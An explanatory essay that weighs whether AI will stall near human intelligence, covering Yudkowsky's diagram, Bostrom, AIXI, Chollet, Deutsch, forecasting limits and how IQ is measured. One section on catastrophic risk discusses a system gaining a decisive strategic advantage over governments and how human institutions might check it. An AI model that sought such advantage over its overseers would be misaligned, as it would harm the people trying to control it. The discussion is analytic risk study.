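# Is human-level intelligence a ceiling for AI? The evidence from human ability, institutions and AI systems

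## What "human-level ceiling" means

A human-level ceiling is a supposed limit on artificial intelligence (AI) at close to human ability, which AI systems either never pass or pass only by using sharply increasing resources. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good took the opposite view. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine would design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes up Good's idea in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but cautions that the improvement could stop at any of several limits, some of them well short of the best possible intelligence.

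AI systems already outperform people at some tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list recent AI results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. They also judge that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough to match a typical person in all areas. What happens next depends partly on how much people differ in ability, since machines would need to improve less to cross a small human range. It also depends on institutions. Firms, markets and sciences already do far more than any individual can, so a machine cleverer than any individual may add less than expected.

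### Yudkowsky's diagram

Much of the modern argument goes back to a drawing that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Because people deal only with other people in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. The line continues to the right of Einstein, representing intelligence greater than his.

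Yudkowsky placed Einstein and the village idiot so close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them amount to "engine tweaks". He thought a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. He also thought the human brain was poorly suited to science. It evolved for hunting and arguing over food, and it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone working sixteen hours a day could have 5,760 of them in a month, but no human physicist comes close to that rate.

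Carl Shulman, another writer on the subject, noticed that some academics seemed to picture the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the professor and Einstein as evenly spaced along the line. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said of Yudkowsky's version that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture, since he had encountered planet-sized brains in science fiction at the age of twelve, but he admitted in the same essay that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. The right-hand part of the line therefore has rather little support. The anatomy supports only the cluster on the left, and only if distance along the line means difference in brain design.

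### Three claims in one picture

People usually draw three claims from the diagram: that the human range, from the weakest ordinary adult to the best living person, is narrow, that there is a great deal of room above it, and that AI will cross it quickly. These claims tend to appear together. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, makes all three within a few lines. It says that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between the idiot and a mouse, that the human level is not a natural plateau, and that computers will be as smart as humans "but only briefly", a phrase it takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge.

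*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, treats the width of the human range and the effort of crossing it as separate matters, and sets aside how far intelligence might reach above people. It compares the width with the space *below* the human range. This is sensible, because if "narrow" meant narrow compared with the whole scale of possible intelligence, the human range would count as narrow simply because there was a lot of room above it.

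Three imaginary tests show how independent the claims are. On each, a higher score is better and an AI system starts from zero.

| Test | Weakest ordinary adult | Best living person | Best possible score | Years AI takes to cross the human range | The only claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | 96 | 40 | Narrow range |
| B | 10 | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | Room above |
| C | 10 | 95 | 96 | 1 | Fast crossing |

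On test A, people score close to the maximum, and the last few points come very slowly. On test B, the human range is five times as wide as the range of scores below it, and the range above it is enormous. On test C, a new training method takes the machine through a very wide human range in a year, leaving it almost no room to improve.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and brain anatomy does not provide it. AI Impacts points out that runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the worst runners are nowhere near as good as the best. In 2025, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, but he was talking about the width of the human range, not how much room there is above it.

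The width of the human range also depends on the units used to measure it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that any talk of width assumes intelligences can be ranked along a single line. Even if they can, a ranking gives only their order, not the distances between them. Ord illustrates the problem with chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and a world champion at 2,800, so the champion is 2,000 points better, or 100,000 times as strong. Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the human range look narrower. The choice of scale does not affect how many years an AI system takes to cross the range.

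### More than one way to be better

A mind can also be better in different ways, which a single line doesn't show. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", and described three forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces the definitions. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

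In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on the book, applied the three forms to the small task of quickly finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. It is hard even to state what a mind of ten times the *quality* would do, since nobody knows how to multiply quality by ten. Bostrom conveyed the idea of quality by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Collectives do best where the work splits into parallel parts, but their size adds communication overhead. Bostrom expected that any of the three forms could eventually produce the other two, so over a long enough period they could all do the same things.

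A ceiling on one form of superintelligence need not limit the others. Even if AI systems never reason better than a good human expert, an owner could still run a million copies of one, each at many times human speed. Conversely, *Building Safer AGI* warns that a machine whose hardware limits it to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

### Four things a ceiling might be

Physics sets the highest ceiling. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only so much information. Genewein and colleagues add the limits of logic and computation, under which some questions have no computable answer. None of these limits is set at the level of the human brain. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives the top speed of signals in human nerve fibres as seventy-five metres per second, about a four-millionth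 of the speed possible in a machine, and attributes the brain's size to factors such as the width of a primate's birth canal. Engineering may impose lower ceilings. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows, as could the best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI.

A limit from training on human work is different because it would explain why AI might stall near human level in particular. Today's systems learn mostly from things people have written. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, uses the term "abstraction barrier" for the worry that a system trained on human concepts may recombine them brilliantly but never form a new one. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would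 reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. The new proofs that AI systems have produced show that training on human work does not confine them to results people already had. The proofs are weaker evidence against Lerchner's worry, because a new theorem can come from old concepts. Even if the barrier is real, the report adds, large numbers of human-level systems working together might get past it.

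Other limits come from the task itself. Any attentive adult can play perfect noughts and crosses, so no machine will ever play it better. The gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance is called the headroom, and in this game it is zero. Forecasting has a similar limit, called irreducible error, which remains however able the forecaster is because the outcome depends on noise or on facts that nobody can observe. For example, nobody can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. An AI system that levels off at human performance on a task with no headroom cannot improve further, and we can't infer anything from that plateau about its ability on other tasks.

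The remaining kind of limit is on what ability can achieve in the world. Even a brilliant biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies or the weather cannot run faster than the things they study, unless someone can simulate those things accurately enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials. Under such a limit, AI ability could keep rising for decades while its results rose much more slowly, and an observer who looked only at the results might mistake this for a limit on ability.

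### Which humans?

"Human level" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which humans. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, calls the phrase a sociological comparison rather than a definition, since people vary with schooling, culture and tools, and there is no standard set of tasks for comparing them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that in AI testing, the "human" score beside a model's score often comes from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or paid online volunteers.

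Their remedy is to grade each question by how many people on Earth could answer it. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the question's level is −log *p*. With base-10 logarithms, one person in ten could answer a level-1 question, and one in a thousand could answer a level-3 question. The shares are estimates, which a language model extrapolates from the results of smaller groups. The scale works well within the human range but cannot measure ability above it. With about eight billion people alive, a question that exactly one of them can answer is slightly below level 10, and a question that nobody can answer has no level.

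Three yardsticks recur in the debate: the median adult, the best expert, and the large organisation. Genewein and colleagues use the first and last. They define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that roughly matches the median individual on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything people do, which excludes narrow systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. If there were twenty thousand experts, it would surpass 200,000 person-years of their work in about a year.

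The experts are limited to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable. Without a fixed date, "what humans can do" would keep changing, and in the extreme case a group of humans could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it. A system that performed at expert level on everything, and no higher, would fall between the two definitions, although the report grants that it too would arguably be a kind of superintelligence. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Bostrom had used a still broader comparison, which included "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity".

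### Why the answer bears on catastrophic risk

For safety, the most important comparison is with large organisations, because people would use them to keep a dangerous AI system in check. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position to its brains and the complex social organisation they made possible. That social organisation produced regulators, armies and the security staff of AI companies. A system that is more capable than any one person might still be less capable than these groups, and some writers already call corporations superintelligent because they are more capable than any one person.

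*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, restates the book's central claim: a system with enough intelligence relative to other intelligent systems, including governments, gains a "decisive strategic advantage" and determines the world's fate. The critique objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that allows measurement. This is a reasonable objection, because without a measure we can't say how much intelligence is "enough". But a ceiling would still matter to the claim, which is about relative ability. If AI levelled off a little above the best individual experts, a government would keep the advantage of having many people until somebody ran many copies of the system.

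The speed of improvement matters as well as its end point. Ord warns that if AI systems come to do most of the work of designing their successors, the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind could widen, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Larger jumps between one model and the next would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A ceiling low enough to stop improvement early would reduce both dangers. A limit on what ability can achieve in the world would help in another way. If a system far more capable than any organisation still depended on laboratories and factories, it would have to wait for them, which would give the people who run them time to notice a problem and refuse to cooperate.

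## Theoretical limits on intelligence, human and machine

### Brains and hardware

The first argument that human-level intelligence is not a special limit is that computers don't share the brain's physical constraints. Neurons are slow, the brain gets its energy from food, and it has to fit inside a skull.

| | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Switching speed | Usually a few hundred firings per second at most | Several billion clock cycles per second |
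| Signal speed | About 75 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Power | About 20 watts | About a billion watts in the largest data centres |
| Size | Must fit the skull and the birth canal | Depends on land, money and electricity |
| Redesign | Mutation and selection over many generations | Engineers can start again from scratch |

Slow signals also limit the brain's size. A nerve signal takes two milliseconds to cross a brain fifteen centimetres long. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could in principle send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. Neurons are also slow, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* puts the limit for a rapid computation in the brain at about a hundred sequential steps. The brain therefore has to do many things in parallel. A computer can also work in parallel, and it can run many more steps in sequence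 in the same time.

People dominate other animals because they are clever, but that doesn't mean natural selection kept making them cleverer until there was little left to gain. Natural selection favours greater intelligence only if it leads to more surviving children overall. The brain already uses up to a fifth of the body's energy, bigger heads make birth more dangerous, and someone whose brain uses less energy can copy a clever neighbour's inventions. Evolution also works by small changes to what is already there, so at most it could have produced the best brain for a primate on a primate's diet.

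None of this guarantees that a machine will be intelligent. Supercomputers in the 1990s had fast switches and signals but couldn't hold a conversation. We can conclude from the figures only that a machine with the right software wouldn't be bound by the brain's limits.

### Advantages of being digital

In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. The table compares each advantage with its closest human equivalent.

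| Advantage | What an AI system can do | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Read one book in several hours |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or along more lines at once, on more hardware | Ask more people |
| Memory | Hold far more in mind at once, and memorise much of the internet | Hold about seven items in mind, and take notes |
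| Independence from hardware | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | None |
| Exact copying | Duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, pause it, or restore it from a backup | Train another person for twenty years |
| Sharing of experience | Pass recorded experience, or the learning drawn from it, straight to other copies | Talk and write |

Copying is probably the most important of these. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI programs threefold. Multiplied together, these would let an owner run roughly ten times as many copies each year, or about ten billion after a decade for every one running today. That is hard to believe, because spending would have to rise almost ten-thousandfold, more than the world economy could pay for. But they cautiously estimate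 that even if spending did not grow, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall about a millionfold over the decade.

Most of the six advantages let AI systems run faster or in greater numbers rather than think better, though memory may be an exception. One human handicap, how little information people can take in and give out, may even be useful. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that it makes people form compact ideas about the world and each other. A machine that can exchange far more information may never need such ideas. AI systems seem to learn some of them from human writing, but nobody knows whether they learn enough. Lerchner raises a similar concern about an abstraction barrier.

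Genewein and colleagues think AI probably won't level off near the human level, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together. Their claim is compatible with a ceiling on how well any single system thinks. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that intelligence is not one simple quantity and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But it argues that there is no reason to expect one close to the human range.

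### A scale that does not stop at people

Asking how far intelligence could go requires a scale that extends beyond humans. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express this as a formula.

An agent is anything that receives signals and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game of chess or a bet on a coin. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is then

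Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

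The measure favours agents that prefer simple explanations, because simple environments carry most of the weight. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. An agent that bets on the simpler rule will usually score higher.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can play only chess, one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many. A trivial program scores higher if it keeps a table of which actions earned a reward after which observations, since it can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would score. Much of the brain processes information from human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already do better than people across all computable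 environments.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) raises the same suspicion. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, and people mostly don't notice the domains they could never master. For example, people who are shown a few points on a map quickly find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks look similar, but only finding a short route resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

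### The perfect agent

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can beat AIXI on the Legg-Hutter measure, because that measure is exactly what AIXI maximises.

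Even AIXI would have limits. Some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, so its score must be below 1. It can also do worse than a less intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, until the thirteenth note, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. After twelve notes, a perfect reasoner would say yes and die, while someone who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive.

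We can't use AIXI to measure how close people are to the top, because no program can work out K for every environment, so nobody can run AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary computer programs can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes, but the proof has no practical use. If rewards in the distant future count for very little, a program can follow a table of AIXI's choices for enough early steps and then do anything at all. But if an environment can send ten different signals at each step, a table covering just twenty steps would need more than ten billion billion entries, and there is no general method for filling them in.

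The scores also depend on the choice of programming language, because K is the length of the shortest program and that length varies between languages. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but a change of twenty bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter constructed a language in which the most likely environment permanently withholds all reward from any agent that departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour. If that pattern is doing nothing, an agent that does nothing scores almost as well as the best possible agent. Legg and Hutter had expected reasonable choices of language to make little difference to the scores of very capable agents. They may be right, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "reasonable".

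Legg (2011) later investigated a practical version of the test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any such version can only approximate the original. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. Brute-force approximations to AIXI improve with more computing power, but steady gains require enormous increases. Genewein and colleagues also find some encouragement in the theory. Training a large model to predict text is, on one view, a limited version of AIXI's method of prediction, and no known theoretical obstacle prevents that approach from reaching superintelligence. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

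### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC, thinks that people may be near a limit of a different kind. In March 2026 he wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than an unbounded quantity like height. A learner is more intelligent if it gets more ability to handle new situations from the same experience. Since experience contains only so much information, there must be a best possible ratio. Chollet compared improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since at some point the ball is already very round. He thought that smart people were not quite at the optimum. He expected machines to have greater speed and better memory, but said that people could mostly get these from external tools.

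Chollet is right that such a ratio has a maximum, but we cannot infer from this how close people are to it. Suppose a perfect learner scores 100. If the best people score 90, a machine could beat them by at most about 11 per cent, but if they score 9, it could score about eleven times as high.

The main evidence for a high human score is that people learn from very few examples. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, gives the human score on ARC as about 85 per cent. But designers of such tests tend to leave out puzzles that people can't solve, so the result is weak evidence of how few examples a perfect learner would need. Chollet wrote in 2019 that human thinking is highly specialised, and that there was no reason in advance to take its efficiency as an upper bound.

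Towell relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method can therefore be optimal only for a particular set of problems. But most possible problems have no pattern, and nobody will ever face them, so people could still be close to the optimum for the problems our universe contains.

The objection about external tools is better. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the person reading it can still think about only seven or so at a time. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables from 500. Examining one group every second would take about 47 million years, and might still miss a pattern that no group of seven reveals. Towell's example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another at once. Biologists with notebooks and supercomputers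 could not solve the problem for decades, until DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes.

However, a person can grasp a pattern with many variables if it follows a short rule. If a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up, looking at any seven switches doesn't help predict whether it is on, but a person who guesses the rule can check it with pencil and paper. Towell's argument therefore depends on patterns that have many interacting parts and no short rule behind them.

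The economist Noah Smith thinks there may be many such patterns. In 2025 he had himself suggested that people might be close to the theoretical maximum at judgement and a few other skills. In a 2026 reply to Chollet, he argued that machines could transform the economy even if that were so. One reason is that machines can be copied by anyone with the money to build another data centre, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. Smith's other reasons include what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that a machine can use but that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain.

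Smith's main example is language. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would explain how people convey meaning, with little success, and then AI models learned to write like people without such rules. This is rather weak evidence of a human limit, since people already spoke fluently without knowing the rules. Protein folding is a better example, because people could neither state the rules nor make the predictions. Smith speculates that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might also follow cloud laws.

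Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built, and that holding thousands of variables in mind is memory rather than intelligence. He may be entitled to define intelligence that way, but doing so makes the limit much less important, because a machine at the limit could still do science that no group of people could do by passing notes to one another. And if AI systems count as tools, then people with tools can by definition do whatever AI can, so comparing the two is uninformative.

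### The universality argument

Another reason to think that human intelligence is already at the upper limit comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that can carry out any calculation made of definite steps, given unlimited time and tape to write on. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same steps, so a person can compute anything a machine can, and a machine can only be faster or have more memory. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), this is why some experts consider the human level special.

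The physicist David Deutsch is a prominent defender of the argument. Writing for the Oxford Martin School, he uses universality to show that human-level AI must be possible, since a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain, if it has "enough time and memory". In a passage quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he uses the same idea to argue against the possibility of superior minds. He is replying to people who suspect that parts of reality are beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If the problem is only speed and memory, he says, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast summed up Deutsch as expecting that AIs will be "no more fundamentally intelligent than humans".

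The argument shows that a person with enough time could, in principle, do any calculation a machine can, but the time needed can be very long. A modern AI chip performs about a million billion simple operations per second. Someone who worked out one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to reproduce a single second of the chip's work. A home computer from 1980 was universal in the same sense, since it could have run any program written today with enough disks and time, yet computers have kept improving since then.

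Memory is a further limit. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) gives the example of a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, and so cannot directly express a computation that needs six. Writing on more paper helps only if the computation can be split into smaller pieces. One reply to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* concludes that a limit on quantity becomes a limit on quality, because it restricts which ideas a mind can entertain.

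A defender of Deutsch could say that understanding doesn't require following every step. Nobody tracks individual molecules to understand why a kettle boils, because temperature summarizes their motion. If every important truth has an explanation short enough for a person, people can eventually understand everything that matters. But if some of Smith's cloud laws are real, they have no such explanation, and universality gives no reason to think that none of them are real.

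*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human-level AI is impossible because brains belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. This would put the ceiling for machines below human level. Genewein and colleagues take the usual view that a computer can simulate any physical process, though they note that the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested an exception for consciousness. In any case, a machine doesn't have to model a brain to outperform one, and AI systems have recently proved new theorems without simulating a mathematician.

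### Irreducible error

Some limits apply to every mind. Suppose that someone wants to predict a quantity *Y*, such as next year's wheat harvest, from *X*, which stands for everything that anyone can observe today. The harvest has a part that depends on those observations and a part that doesn't:

*Y* = f(*X*) + ε

Here f(*X*) is the average outcome given the observations, and ε is noise, which averages zero whatever the observations are. If the forecaster predicts g(*X*), the error is

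*Y* − g(*X*) = [f(*X*) − g(*X*)] + ε

Squaring the right-hand side gives [f(*X*) − g(*X*)]², plus ε², plus twice the product of the two parts. The product averages zero because the noise does. That leaves

average squared error = average of [f(*X*) − g(*X*)]² + variance of ε

Better reasoning can reduce only the first term. A perfect forecaster brings it to zero and is still left with the noise.

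A single yes-or-no event shows how little room this can leave. Suppose a party has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an average squared error of 0.22, which is hardly any worse. Yet the difference could be worth a lot of money, because someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the party wins makes an average profit of 17 per cent.

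The formula can't show how much of people's error is noise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suspect that noise accounts for most of the error in fields such as geopolitics, a claim that forecasting contests can test. The amount of noise can also change, because it depends on what anyone can observe. A coin toss is pure chance to a spectator, but someone with a fast enough camera could measure the spin and predict the landing. An AI system that invented better instruments would turn some of today's noise into information it could reason about.

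### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial measurement is off by δ, then after a time *t* the forecast is off by about δ × e^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ × e^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

*T* = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

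If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who measures the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees can predict ten days ahead, because the error takes five doublings to grow that large. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would allow almost ten more doublings, or about twenty more days, and a further thousandfold improvement would add another twenty. To predict an extra year ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. The limit is tighter in the real atmosphere, because errors at small scales double faster than errors at large ones.

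Intelligence is not a term in the formula, and it can extend the forecast horizon only through better instruments and models. Because the horizon grows logarithmically as errors shrink, these improvements add only a few days. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have used similar reasoning to argue that AI will gain less of an advantage in long-term strategy than in short-term tasks. But people are near the limit only if their forecasts fail mainly because of measurement errors. Where forecasts fail because of a bad model, a more intelligent forecaster could improve them a great deal before reaching the horizon.

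One can also control something without predicting it far ahead. An autopilot cannot predict which gusts will hit the aircraft in an hour, but it keeps the wings level by correcting their angle many times a second. Companies that adjust their prices every day and generals who change plans as reports come in use the same approach. Its success depends on how quickly one can observe and react, and digital systems have a large advantage over humans in this respect.

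### The distance to the known limits

Physics allows much more computation than the brain performs. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could in theory power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Neurons exchange very roughly 10¹⁵ signals per second. Even if each signal were equivalent to a thousand erasures, a machine at the physical limit could do several thousand times as much computation with the same power. This compares only raw computation, and the gain in intelligence might be much smaller.

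The mathematical limits are stricter. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Other problems may take far too long to solve, however fast the computer. Genewein and colleagues point out that these results often concern the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough in practice. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through a thousand towns if it can quickly find one that is nearly as short.

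Theory therefore rules out an all-powerful machine. No AI system will forecast the weather on a particular day ten years ahead, or learn more from an experiment than the results contain. But Genewein and colleagues note that the known limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The limits also do not place a ceiling near human-level intelligence, because none of them depends on human ability.

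## How widely human ability varies

None of the theoretical limits depends on how much people differ, so the width of the human range has to be measured. IQ tests, which psychologists designed to compare people's mental ability, cannot measure it, because an IQ score only ranks people and does not show how far apart they are.

### How psychologists make an IQ score

A test publisher first gives the questions to a few thousand people who together resemble the population. Each person's raw score is the number of correct answers. The publisher ranks the raw scores within each age group, then converts every rank to a position on a bell curve:

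IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Test publishers set IQ scores by ranking people against others of the same age and fitting the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people their age is one standard deviation above average on that curve, so their IQ is 115, whether they answered 31 questions correctly or 58. IQ scores would therefore follow a bell curve however widely ability varied.

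| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people who score at least this | Number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 4 billion |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |

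The IQ scale ends near 195, the score of whoever ranks first in the world. In practice it ends much sooner, because the top scorer in a sample of 2,000 people has an IQ of about 149 and a test publisher can only extrapolate beyond that.

People sometimes use much larger numbers. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) repeats a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could eventually produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, "ie IQ 1000 or so". The usual formula gives 1,600, but neither number means anything as an IQ, because even a score of 1,000 would belong to one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A huge number of standard deviations does make sense for a trait that has its own unit, such as the oil content of maize, which can be measured by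 weight. Plant breeders who selected maize for oil content over a hundred generations produced strains 32 of the original standard deviations apart.

The spread of IQ scores doesn't show how widely human ability varies either, because the scoring method fixes that spread. If height were scored the same way, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 44 would score 130 or more, whether a country's adults ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 metres tall or only from 1.70 to 1.71. So IQ scores support neither Yudkowsky, who drew Einstein almost touching the village idiot, nor Hofstadter, who wanted Einstein far to the right.

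### Wechsler's ratios

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler, who later introduced the modern IQ scale, had already tried to measure directly how widely people vary. He gathered about ninety sets of measurements, some covering nearly 100,000 people. For each trait he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every thousand, leaving out the most extreme person at each end, and divided the larger measurement by the smaller. William Stephenson's 1936 review of the book lists ratios of 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump and 2.44 for body weight. Mental tests gave slightly higher ratios: 2.30 for IQ (then usually mental age divided by actual age), 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning task.

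Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they think. He believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this advantage leads to an enormous difference in what they produce.

Stephenson admired the book but thought that Wechsler could easily have found other numbers. University College London gave its applicants an intelligence test on which the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. The test had a time limit, and slow candidates rarely finished a question. Stephenson expected that more questions and a wider range of candidates would produce ratios in the hundreds.

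A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Body temperatures of 36.0°C and 37.4°C have a ratio of 1.04, but in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.005. On the modern IQ scale, the second-lowest and second-highest scorers in a thousand would score about 56 and 144, a ratio of 2.6. If Wechsler had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score about 207 and 793, a ratio of 3.8.

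Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* quotes Wechsler's explanation that by "capacity" he meant something like volume, as in the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. Lungs that hold six litres hold twice as much as lungs that hold three, but nobody has found a unit of intelligence that allows the same kind of comparison.

Item response theory, which psychologists use to score many modern tests, comes somewhat closer by placing people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, a person of ability θ who faces a question of difficulty b has odds of e^(θ − b) to 1 of getting it right. Someone with an ability of 2 therefore has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 1, while someone with an ability of 0 has a 27 per cent chance. The first person's odds are 7.4 times as good, and the model assumes the same ratio for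 every question on the test. Elo ratings work the same way, with opponents in place of questions.

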